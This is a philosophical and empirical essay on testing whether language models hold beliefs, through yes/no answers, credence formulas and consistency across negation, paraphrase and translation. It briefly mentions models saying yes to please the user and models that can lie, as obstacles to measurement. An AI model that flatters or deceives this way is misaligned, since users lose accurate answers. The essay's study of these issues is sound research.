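In some systems the representations are easy to find. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with memory and planning. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent keeps a written record of its observations and goals, which a language model uses to plan the agent's day. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. The sentences in its record had meaning and influenced its behaviour, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini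 argue that this satisfies Fodor's requirements. A language model on its own has no such record. The repair system of Kassner and colleagues stores sentences in software outside the model, so a representationalist might find it easier to attribute beliefs to the whole system than to the model.

Dispositionalists can reply with Schwitzgebel's story of Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves in every way like a human being. People would naturally say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if they knew nothing about what was inside his head. Behaving like this may require representations, but to a dispositionalist they matter only because they support the behaviour.

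Schwitzgebel also argues on practical grounds that if people used "belief" only for creatures with human mental machinery, and invented "schmelief" for those with the same dispositions but different machinery, they would soon want a third word for what the two have in common. They would use that word more than either of the others. The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that a scientific account of belief should describe the underlying machinery. Schwitzgebel replies that an account tied to human machinery would be a poor guide to whether aliens or AI systems have beliefs.

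The story of Rudolfo is persuasive partly because it assumes that all his dispositions are right. People who test a language model see only some of its answers, and a program that looked up those answers in a list could pass their tests. So a dispositionalist also has a reason to look inside the model, since doing so may help predict how it would answer questions that nobody has asked. Fodor supports inner structure by pointing out that anyone who can believe that the dog chased the cat can also believe that the cat chased the dog. This is easy to explain if beliefs are built from reusable parts, and a dispositionalist needs some other explanation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted.

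### When the only actions are answers

Schwitzgebel notes that a model that only produces text can never believe anything if believing requires bodily action in the world people share, but that it might if verbal dispositions are enough. The model can show three of the four dispositions in his encyclopedia article fairly directly. It can agree with a statement, accept what follows from it and rely on it in the plans it writes for people. The fourth is surprise, which the model can express in writing, but the words would not show whether it felt anything.

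A language model doesn't need to stay dry, so a tester applying Stalnaker's definition has to supply a goal. Suppose a model answers yes to "Is Bergen rainy in November?" The tester could then ask what Maria should pack for a trip to Bergen in November if she hates getting wet, and whether she should go there for a week of dry weather. If the model believes that Bergen is rainy in November, it should recommend a raincoat in the first case and a different destination in the second. If it tells her that Bergen is ideal for dry weather, the tester has to find another belief or goal that explains the advice, or conclude that the model did not fully believe its yes answer.

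## How does the yes-answer test work, and where does it fail?

Written as a formula, the yes-answer test credits a model with believing a statement *s* if

P("yes" | "Is *s* true?") > P("no" | "Is *s* true?")

where the vertical bar means "given the prompt". A model can meet this condition even when "yes" has less than an even chance of coming next, for example if "yes" gets 0.45 and "no" gets 0.30.

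*BeliefBank*, by Kassner and colleagues, stores entries of the form ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). According to a footnote, an entry that labels "a poodle is a bird" as false represents the belief that a poodle is not a bird. This is a stronger reading than the inequality gives, since there a "no" means only that the model doesn't believe the statement. It turns out to be risky to assume that a model that answers "no" to a statement also accepts its negation.

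The test is also syntactic, meaning that it treats two wordings of the same claim as separate beliefs. This is visible in the repair software, which replaces each sentence with a number before it looks for conflicts. "A poodle is a dog" might become 17 and "poodles are dogs" 42, and the two are unrelated unless somebody writes a rule connecting them.

### Kripke's disquotational principle

Philosophers have a similar rule for people, which Saul Kripke calls the disquotational principle in *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979). Under this principle, normal English speakers who assent to a sentence sincerely and after reflection believe what it states. The name comes from removing the quotation marks from the sentence "London is pretty" to describe the belief that London is pretty. A stronger version adds that a speaker who is not reticent and is not disposed to assent to the sentence does not have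 the belief. The yes-answer test resembles the stronger version because it also draws a conclusion from a "no".

A model's "yes" is a form of assent, but it meets the other conditions unevenly. Chatbots mostly use words in their usual senses, as a normal speaker does, although their handling of "not" gives some reason for doubt. The speaker must also answer on reflection, which rules out slips and hasty replies, but the test usually uses the model's first token, before it has written any reasoning. Sincerity is harder to establish, because a model may say yes to please the user. Chatbots can also be reticent, for example by declining medical questions.

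Even when a person meets every condition, the principle can assign them contradictory beliefs. Kripke's example is Pierre, who grew up in France and assents to "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English there, and assents to "London is not pretty", without realizing that both names refer to the same city. If we translate the French sentence, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. Yet he understands both sentences perfectly well, as the philosopher Lewis Powell points out, and sincere, reflective assent might have seemed conclusive evidence of belief. Kripke offers no solution, but he holds that any account of belief must eventually deal with the puzzle.

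The yes-answer test avoids the puzzle as long as it is used only to list the sentences a model accepts. If a bilingual model said yes to both of Pierre's sentences, both would go on the list, and the test would show no conflict between them. The conflict appears when a tester wants to report what the model believes about London. Pierre's answers conflict because nobody has told him that Londres is London. A model that gave his answers might also say yes when asked whether the two names refer to the same city, in which case that explanation would not apply to it.

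### From a yes to a strength of belief

Hofweber and colleagues use the yes answer to define how strongly a model believes something. Philosophers call strength of belief *credence* and express it as a number between 0 and 1. A language model's probabilities are not themselves credences, because they apply to the next token in a text and not to propositions. To connect the two, Hofweber and colleagues propose the Minimal Assent Connection, which makes the model's credence in p depend on how likely the model is to assent when asked "Is it the case that p?"

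They start by equating credence with the probability of "yes". This figure is too low, because the model might agree by saying "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all agreeing replies and call the sum as(p). That sum is still too low. Some of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question, for example by saying that an AI cannot address such matters. They therefore add up the disagreeing replies as well, call this sum ds(p), and leave the evasions out:

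cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.5, other agreeing replies 0.1, "no" 0.2 and evasions 0.2. The first attempt gives a credence of 0.5, the sum of agreeing replies gives 0.6, and the final formula gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Listing every way of agreeing is impractical, so Hofweber and colleagues also suggest an approximation that uses only "yes" and "no", which here gives 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The accuracy of this approximation will vary from model to model.

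The test excludes replies such as "I am quite sure that p". A model should sound sure only if its credence is high, and a tester could not check this independently if sounding sure counted toward the credence.

The formula can mislead when a model mostly evades the question. If a model gives 0.015 to agreement, 0.005 to disagreement and 0.98 to "I can't answer that", its credence is again 0.75, although it would almost never answer yes or no. Testers can guard against this by recording the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) did so for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found a median of 0.968, so evasion was rarely a problem there.

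Hofweber and colleagues say that a high credence should also mean the belief is hard to give up when new evidence comes in. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so a tester would have to present new evidence and see whether the credence changes. They call the quantity it measures "revealed belief", and accept that this measure fails for a model that can lie.

### What the test has in its favour

The yes-answer test is cheap. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about 38,000 questions for $12.38. The test also needs no theory of meaning. A tester who uses paraphrases must first decide which sentences mean the same thing, and one who uses implications must decide what follows from what. Either decision could be wrong, and the tester would then attribute their own mistake to the model.

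Another advantage of the test is that it can record contradictions. Kassner and colleagues describe the model as accepting both that spiders give live birth and that they do not. Their software repaired this contradiction by changing the label of "spiders give live birth" to false. If belief required coherent answers by definition, the model would have had no belief about spiders to repair.

Hofweber and colleagues make the same choice for credence. A rational believer should assent to the negation of p exactly as strongly as it dissents from p, but under their definition a believer can fail to do this and still have credences. Testers therefore have to distinguish an irrational believer from a model whose answers do not express beliefs at all.

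### A lean towards yes or no

People tend to agree with survey items regardless of what they believe, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Braun looked for it in five models. His neutral questions offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. The yes/no version asked only about the first option ("Is this clause valid?"), so a consistent model would say "no" as often as it had chosen the second option. In English, all five models said "no" 31% to 203% more often than that. GPT-4o chose the second option in 37% of the neutral questions but said "no" to 63% of the yes/no ones.

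Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means, because they also said it often when he asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" signals agreement. But the models may instead have become readier to reject a description when the question offered only one, by saying "no" to "Is it valid?" and "yes" to "Do you disagree?" His counts fit this explanation too. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version, so if it were consistent it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question 2,129 times. It did so only 1,476 times, and the other four models also answered "no" less often than their neutral choices implied.

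The wording of the question changed GPT-4o's answers so much that a tester could not treat each "no" as a settled opinion. Correct "no" answers often increased faster than incorrect ones, so the change was not always for the worse. Braun used only legal texts and one prompt for each wording, and he found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

A larger and more recent experiment shows that the direction of the lean depends on the model. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on short inferences about what is likely. In one prompt, they told the model that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asked whether he might be there, so the right answer was yes. In another, they told it that he might be there and asked whether he probably will be, so the right answer was no. They measured accuracy separately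 for questions with the answer "yes" and questions with the answer "no", and called the lower figure the model's "competence floor". A model that always answers yes has a floor of 0, and one that answers at random has a floor of about 0.5.

Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the highest, at 0.675. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answered 54.8% of the questions correctly by saying yes to nearly everything, and its floor was 0.095. IBM's Granite 3.2 8B had a strong bias towards answering no.

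These floors exaggerate the yes-answer test's problem in the stronger models, because they include negated questions, such as "Is it false that…?", while the test uses plain ones. On plain questions, Gemma 4 31B was right about 98% of the time whether the correct answer was yes or no. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was right 89% of the time when the answer was yes and 87% when it was no. But 19 of the 29 models did no better than chance on at least one of these two kinds of plain question. Hasan and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the models answered without the reflection that Kripke's principle requires.

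A tester can detect a strong bias toward answering yes by mixing in obviously false statements. If a model accepts most of those too, its "yes" to "Is a swallow a bird?" is poor evidence that it believes swallows are birds.

### A statement and its negation

A believer who accepts a statement should reject its negation. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), LLaMA-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" These answers may not contradict each other, because the second question is ambiguous. English speakers often use such questions to invite agreement, so a person who answered "yes" could well mean that an albatross is an organism.

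Hasan and colleagues measured how much this ambiguity can matter by writing the same negation in two ways. When the question began "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that…?", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time. When it began "Is it not correct that…?" or "Is it not valid to conclude that…?", the model's accuracy fell to 17.5%, and it answered "yes" 84.5% of the time, up from 23.5%. Averaged over all 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% with the first wording and 33.6% with the second. Some of the answers counted as errors may have been sensible replies to a question the model took as a request for agreement.

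Li and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by asking "Is it true that the label is not X?" Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In most items, the model read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the others, it judged whether a medical abstract supported a positive, negative or inconclusive answer to a research question. For each label, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

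Judged by first-token probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" to both questions in 196 pairs and "yes" to both in 4. By the inequality, the model believed neither the statement nor its negation in 41% of the pairs. That might be acceptable, since a person with no opinion believes neither. But the convention in *BeliefBank* counts each "no" as a belief in the opposite, so the same answers would be 196 pairs of contradictory beliefs.

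Lack of an opinion does not fully explain the answers either. For the label "entailment", which means that the second sentence follows from the first, the model gave an average of 0.11 to the statement that the label applied and only 0.42 to the statement that it did not. The second figure should have been 0.89. The word "not" wasn't the main difficulty either. Li and colleagues also asked whether the label was one of the other two, which is equivalent to "not X". Coherent answers would average 2/3 for either wording, but the model averaged about 0.50 for "not X" and 0.43 for "either Y or Z".

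Hofweber and colleagues explain why such numbers are a fault in any believer that aims at the truth. A common penalty for inaccuracy, the Brier score, squares the gap between each credence and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false) and adds up the results. With credences of 0.11 in a statement and 0.42 in its negation, the penalty is 0.89² + 0.42², or about 0.97, if the statement is true, and 0.11² + 0.58², or about 0.35, if it is false. Credences of 0.345 and 0.655, which add up to 1, lower these penalties to about 0.86 and 0.24, so they are more accurate whether the statement is true or false. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues apply the argument only to models that developers have trained to be truthful, because there is no reason for a model that merely imitates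 contradictory text to be coherent.

Recent models also mishandle negation, and not only in yes/no questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares the answers of eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, to prompts with and without a negation. The negation should have changed the answer, but it did so in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. In the other cases, the models repeated the answer that the negation had ruled out. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 86.6% of the groups of reformulated questions consistently, but only 50% of the groups with nested negations. Step-by-step reasoning helped particularly with nested negations, which suggests that a model's first answer to such questions is an especially poor guide to what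 it would accept on reflection.

The pattern across model sizes seems to have changed. In 2023, *Language models are not naysayers* reported that larger models were less sensitive to negation, and that the smallest GPT-neo model did best. In Hasan and colleagues' tests, the larger Gemma and Qwen models generally had higher floors than the smaller ones.

### The format of the answer

Li and colleagues also asked Qwen3.8-27B to write its probabilities for "yes" and "no" as numbers. With this method, the model accepted both the statement and its negation in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10, so its more common error was now accepting both rather than rejecting both. The two probabilities of "yes" in a pair should add up to 1. Their sum was off by 0.122 on average with the written probabilities and by 0.293 with the first-token probabilities.

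The written numbers look more coherent, but 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. Those two figures add up to 1, so the improvement may come partly from a habit of writing conventional numbers. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how the answer is read, not only from the model's underlying judgement. A description of the yes-answer test is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the tester gets the yes from the model.

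A label's probability also depends on whether the model is offered the options separately or together. When Li and colleagues asked separately whether each of the three labels applied, the first-token probabilities of "yes" added up to 0.71 on average, although exactly one label had to apply. When they asked the model to choose among the three, each label's probability differed from its yes/no probability by 0.13 on average. Training for the task seems to help but does not remove the problem. For Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe trained to return probabilities for decisions, the probabilities of a statement and its negation missed a total of 1 by only 0.064. Its probabilities for the three labels still added up to 1.14, and their total exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

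Changing the opening phrase of a question had a smaller effect. Hasan and colleagues began their plain questions with phrases such as "Is it true that", "Is it correct that" and "Does it follow that", and average accuracy stayed between 67.6% and 71.4%. A tester can probably choose freely among these phrases, but switching between yes/no questions, lists of options and written probabilities needs more care.

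### When the yes/no answer conflicts with free text

A model's yes-or-no answers may not agree with the other text it writes. Researchers call this the generator-validator gap, because the model generates its own answer in one case and judges a given answer in the other. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Its most likely next token after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but when asked "Do you think olives are fruit?", it answered no. The yes-answer test would therefore count the model as not believing that olives are fruit, even though that is how it would most likely complete the sentence.

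A low probability in free text does not conflict with a yes answer in the same way. Gemma-2-2B said yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" was a rather unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". A person would probably end that sentence with "dog" and still accept that poodles are mammals. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) allows for competition between correct answers. Under its definition, a model is consistent with its beliefs if the validator accepts exactly the answers the model believes correct, and the generator gives some probability to each of these and none to any other. "Mammal" therefore needs some probability, but not a high one. Real models cannot quite meet this standard, because they give every token at least a tiny probability.

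Rodriguez and colleagues set a stricter standard, which is that the more likely a model is to write an answer, the more likely it should be to accept it. They measured this with a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For pairs such as "bee" and "insect", Gemma-2-2B reached 0.76. But half of the pairs were false, and much of the agreement arose because the model was usually more likely to both write and accept true pairs than false ones. The correlation was only 0.55 among the true pairs and 0.45 among the false ones. If the probability of "yes" measured strength of belief, then strength of belief would predict what this model writes only moderately well.

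Training can bring a model's yes answers closer to its completions. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained the model to rank its yes answers in the same order as its completions, the correlation between the two rose to 0.94. But its yes/no answers became slightly worse at separating true pairs from false ones, with their score falling from 97.0 to 93.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. So making the two more consistent doesn't guarantee that either becomes more accurate. The models in these experiments had only two or three billion parameters, and the gap may be smaller in larger ones.

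A model's answer can also depend on the length of the text it is writing. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared 16 models' answers to single questions with their answers to the same questions within a longer request. A model may give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked directly, but give a different date in an account of his life. The paper found such mismatches systematically across 600 queries. Accuracy depended on where in the text a fact came up, and a run of correct or incorrect answers made another of the same kind more likely. A wrong date in a long text might therefore come from the preceding sentences rather than from a lasting belief about Einstein.

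The model in Kassner and colleagues' 2023 system writes reasons for each of its answers, so they had to decide which kind of output counts as its belief. After the model writes "a giraffe is a mammal", for example, it is asked whether that sentence is true. If it answers no, the software labels the sentence false, even though the model just gave it as a reason. This sensibly filters out invented reasons, since a model asked for reasons will usually produce some whether or not good ones exist. But the "no" can be the mistake, as the olives example shows.

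## Does the model give the same answer when the question is reworded?

Someone who believes that eagles are birds should say yes to both "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?", because both questions are about the same proposition. If she said yes to one and no to the other, we would suspect that she had misheard or misunderstood one of them. If she had understood both, it would be hard to say whether she believed that eagles are birds.

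Agreement across rewordings also matters for prediction, since users phrase the same question differently. If a model's "yes" depends on the exact words "Are eagles birds?", it predicts little beyond the model's answer to that exact question.

### Counting agreement

Paraphrase consistency is the share of pairs of equivalent questions to which a model gives the same answer. Suppose a tester asks the same question about eagles in four ways, and the model answers "yes" three times and "no" once. Four questions form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs. The three "yes" answers form three matching pairs, and the "no" forms a mismatched pair with each "yes". Paraphrase consistency is therefore 50%, although 75% of the answers are "yes".

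If a model says yes to each wording with probability *p*, independently of its other answers, two answers match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 0.82 for *p* = 0.9 and 0.5 for a coin toss (*p* = 0.5). So a match rate of 50% on yes/no questions may be no better than chance. On open questions, such as where somebody was born, two random guesses would rarely match, so the same rate would be stronger evidence that the model isn't guessing at random.

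Paraphrase consistency also doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. Four "no" answers about eagles would score 100%, just like four "yes" answers, so a tester also has to check that the answers are "yes" before crediting the model with the belief that eagles are birds.

### The measurements of 2021

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). They built ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as that between a television series and the channel that first showed it. A model had to fill the gap in "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and in "Seinfeld premiered on ___", choosing from a list of possible names. For each fact, the researchers compared the model's answers across every pair of patterns, using only the 31 relations with a single right answer.

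The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers for 61.1% of the pairs, with 92% for capital cities but only 44% for who owns what. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it filled the gap with Amsterdam in the pattern "was born in", Madagascar in "is native to", and Luxembourg in "___-born person". It would be odd to credit the model with any belief about his birthplace. By contrast, it named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three patterns that Elazar and colleagues list. This answer is wrong, but one would expect such consistency from a model with a false belief.

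Hase and colleagues used the measure to look for beliefs in models with about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained the models to answer open questions and averaged the results of five training runs. The zsRE question set contains pairs such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" Paraphrase consistency was 69.5% on zsRE and 25.8% on a set they built from the Wikidata5m database.

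The Wikidata5m result may understate how consistent the models were. Its prompts were stilted, for example "Mary Good has relation 'award received' to", and many had several correct completions. A model that named one of Mary Good's awards for one wording and a different award for another would count as inconsistent, although it could believe that she won both. Elazar and colleagues left relations with several correct answers out of their consistency score for this reason.

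On zsRE, consistency was 91.8% when the model had answered the main question correctly and 61.4% when it had not. Since overall consistency was 69.5%, the models must have answered only about a quarter of the main questions correctly. Their correct answers mostly stayed the same when the question was reworded, which is some evidence that they were more than lucky guesses. Wrong answers also stayed the same more often than not, as stable false beliefs would, but a model that gives the same default guess to any question about football teams would produce the same pattern.

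Hase and colleagues concluded from these scores and mixed results on implications that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. None of the paraphrase scores came from yes/no questions, so they don't directly show how often a model that answered "yes" would do so again if the question were reworded.

### Newer models

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. They also used open questions, and they had each model always produce its most likely text so that random sampling could not cause differences between answers. They labelled every answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted the sets of equivalent questions whose answers received different labels.

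The table gives this share for four of the models. SimpleQA has hard factual questions, TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 has harder ones.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.7% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 35.5% | 25.8% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 8.2% | 41.1% | 47.6% | 27.1% |
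| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4.2% | 29.9% | 28.5% | 31.8% |

We cannot subtract these percentages from 100 and compare the results with the 2021 scores. Here, one deviant answer makes a whole set inconsistent, while the pair measure still counts the remaining matches. But this measure also treats a model as consistent if it names Lyon in one answer and Marseille in another, as long as both are wrong.

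Most of this variation doesn't show up in overall accuracy, so a tester can't use an accuracy score to judge whether a model keeps a particular answer when the question is reworded. Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters got 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording, and also 16.9% when Faghih and colleagues took the most common label across the wordings. But for 23.1% of the questions, the original answer's label differed from the most common one. The model lost some correct answers through rewording and gained about as many.

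Larger Qwen 3 models were generally more accurate and more consistent. Letting them reason at length before answering helped further but did not make them fully consistent.

Yes/no questions show a similar spread. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, asked nine models whether mathematical theorems were true, then reworded each question in about six ways, for example by turning √*x* ≥ 0 into 0 ≤ √*x*. All nine models accepted 43 of the theorems in their standard wording, so by the yes-answer test they all believed those 43. At least one rewording changed the answer of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for 18 of these theorems, but changed DeepSeek V3's answer for only two.

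Which model did better also depended on the kind of rewording. Claude Sonnet got 16.7% of the questions wrong when the two sides of a comparison were swapped, while GPT-4o got them all right. When the rewording replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o got 10% wrong and Claude got 6–8% wrong.

The problem seems to have narrowed since 2021. The best early models often changed their answers about birthplaces and television channels when a question was reworded, while large recent models give consistent answers to many ordinary questions. These large models still change many of their answers about obscure facts, and small models are still inconsistent on much easier questions.

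### The same question in another language

Translation is a more demanding kind of rewording, because the sentences may have no words in common. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, asked eight models whether each of 1,500 claims was true or false, in English and seven other languages. When a model judged a claim correctly in English, it also judged it correctly in another language 84.3% of the time on average. The figure was 90.3% for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 71.5% for a Mistral model with 7 billion.

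Plain yes answers might agree less often than this. Ahmad and colleagues set the cut-off between "true" and "false" separately for each language, so that a general lean towards one answer in, say, Turkish would not count as disagreement. They also took the translations from an existing dataset without reviewing them, so translation errors may have caused some of the mismatches.

The most extreme case was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Given one true and one false claim, it scored the true one higher about 86% of the time in English but only 52% of the time in Arabic, barely better than guessing. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could separate true from false Arabic claims, with a score of 87%. When the researchers shifted and rotated the Arabic activity to line up with the English, without changing the model itself, the model's own score in Arabic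 rose from 52% to 84%.

Kripke's disquotational principle applies only to normal speakers of a language, and this model was perhaps not a normal speaker of Arabic. If so, its Arabic answers are weak evidence against beliefs it expressed in English, just as a tourist's mistakes in Arabic would be. But the classifier doesn't prove that the model had those beliefs either. The researchers trained the classifier on the right answers, so it shows that the model contained the information, which may not be enough for belief.

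Some mismatches resemble the case of Pierre, who did not realize that Londres was London. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models are more consistent across languages when they translate the names involved better. Putting the English name into a foreign-language question made their answers more accurate and more consistent. A tester could therefore check whether a model matches the two names before concluding that it holds contradictory beliefs. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) found in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* that consistency also varies with language family and script.

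Models still differ widely in how consistently they answer across languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compared how often four open models, including Llama 4 Maverick, gave each possible answer in different languages, and found their factual answers systematically unstable. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 gave the same yes-or-no answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of a set of political votes, compared with 93.8% for Claude and 50% for Mistral. These questions were about how to vote, not about facts, so the answers may be more like preferences than beliefs.

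### Agreement without belief

A model can be perfectly consistent even if its answers don't depend on whom or what the question is about. Elazar and colleagues tested a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, such as the same city for everyone's birthplace. It scored 100% for consistency and 23.1% for accuracy. They also trained BERT-base only to give matching answers, which raised its consistency from 58.2% to 80.8% but lowered its accuracy from 45.6% to 16.9%.

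Llama 3.1's surprisingly good result on SimpleQA in the table above has a similar explanation. Only 4.2% of its question sets had conflicting labels, compared with 29.7% for GPT-4.1, but this was because it hardly ever answered. In a separate test on some of these questions, it declined to answer 95.3% of the time. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise found that the models with the most stable answers were often not very accurate.

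A model can answer reworded yes/no questions consistently just because it is biased towards one answer. Thomas and Thomas used only true theorems, so a program that always printed "yes" would have passed all their rewordings. *SWORD* (2026), which tested models on true statements and distorted versions of them in several languages, attributes Qwen 3's apparent stability on the distorted statements to a bias towards "false".

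The political votes show how much a lean toward yes or no can add to agreement. Grok and Qwen each gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of the votes. Qwen said yes about half the time in every language, so unrelated answers would have matched in all four on about 12% of the votes. Grok said yes only 6% to 17% of the time, depending on the language, so unrelated answers would have matched on about 61%. Dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement gives 0.81 for Qwen and 0.57 for Grok. Grok's agreement is therefore weaker evidence that its answers depend on the particular proposal. Its answers could still be sincere, since a person who opposed nearly every proposal would also say no nearly every time.

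Accuracy can also distort the measure, because a perfectly accurate model is automatically perfectly consistent, so a rise in consistency may just reflect better answers. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore compares methods separately on pairs where both answers are right, where one is, and where neither is. The pairs with two wrong answers are especially useful for studying belief, because the answers can't match simply by both being correct. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) found that the training method with the highest accuracy on questions like those in training did not give the highest consistency. The method that increased consistency most did not carry over to free-form answers.

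### Who decides that two sentences mean the same?

Every score so far depends on someone judging that the wordings are equivalent. Elazar and colleagues had experts discuss the patterns until they agreed, then asked graduate students to check a sample, and the students accepted 95.5% of the pairs. But they deliberately used a loose standard, which they call quasi-paraphrase. Someone born in Madagascar to Dutch parents on a short visit "was born in" Madagascar but may not be "native to" it, so different answers to those two wordings are not always a contradiction.

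In more recent work, a language model often writes the paraphrases. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) instructs a model to keep the "same truth conditions", meaning the new question must have the same correct answer in every possible situation. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write and then check the paraphrases, and used a different model to test whether each version implied the other. People checked about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% had the same meaning, depending on the dataset.

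Mistakes in rewording can be much more common. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 of their machine-written rewordings of phrases such as "if and only if" and found that 47% had changed the meaning. They flagged a rewording when at least six of the nine models rejected it after accepting the original. This check takes little effort and found real errors, but relying on it alone would be circular, because throwing out the wordings that most models reject will make the models look more consistent on the rest.

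Even if we knew the exact truth conditions of every sentence, matching them would be too loose a standard for paraphrase in mathematics. A theorem is true in every possible situation, so all theorems have the same truth conditions. But a child can believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without believing Fermat's last theorem.

Equivalence between sentences is a difficult guide to what someone believes. In 1892 Gottlob Frege discussed the morning star and the evening star, which are both the planet Venus. Someone who doesn't know this may accept that the morning star is a body lit by the sun and deny that the evening star is, even though they understand both sentences. Frege concluded that the sentences express different thoughts.

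Hase and colleagues reworded prompts by using other names for the same person, for example "Mary Lowe Good" for "Mary Good", which raises Frege's problem. A model that answers differently could be like a person who has heard of Mary Good's award but does not know that Mary Lowe Good is the same woman. A stricter tester could accept only rewordings that express the same thought in Frege's sense. But for Frege, two sentences express different thoughts if someone who understands both could accept one and not the other. If a tester treated every mismatch between answers as proof that the thoughts differ, no model could fail the test.

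Benson Mates argued in 1950 that even exact synonyms may not be interchangeable in reports of what someone believes. "Fortnight" means a period of fourteen days. Nobody doubts that whoever believes the holiday lasted a fortnight believes that it lasted a fortnight, but a person could well doubt that whoever believes this also believes that it lasted a period of fourteen days. If that doubt is reasonable, swapping the synonyms can turn a true report of someone's belief into one that is open to question.

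Alonzo Church replied in 1954 by translating the doubtful sentence into German, which has no single word for "fortnight". Both halves of the translation contain the same German phrase, so the sentence means only that whoever believes something believes it. Church concluded that the doubt must be about English words, and concerns whether everyone who assents to one sentence would assent to the other. If he is right, a model that answers yes to "fortnight" and no to "a period of fourteen days" might have a gap in its English rather than in its beliefs about the holiday. One could object that a translation that merges two expressions may lose a difference between them.

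Church had used translation for a different purpose in 1950, to argue against the idea that reports of belief are really about sentences. His argument also applies to the yes-answer test. Suppose "The model believes that swallows are birds" meant "The model answers 'yes' to 'Is a swallow a bird?'". If the first sentence is translated into German, a reader who knows no English can learn from it what the model believes about swallows. A proper translation of the second sentence keeps the English question in quotation marks, so the same reader learns only that the model gives a certain reply to some foreign words. The two sentences therefore cannot mean the same thing.

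Defenders of the yes-answer test can accept this, because an operational definition need not capture what a word means. But they must still explain when a reply to an English question entitles them to report a belief to a German reader. It would help to justify such a report if the model gave the same answer across wordings and languages.

### How much agreement is enough?

The strictest rule would credit a model with a belief only if it said yes to every wording. Many people would fail this test. Someone who is right about eagles but makes a mistake on 5% of questions, through inattention or misreading, would answer 20 wordings correctly only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Adding more wordings would make them less likely to pass, even though their belief hadn't changed. Someone who knew their holiday lasted two weeks would also fail if one wording used "fortnight" and they didn't know the word.

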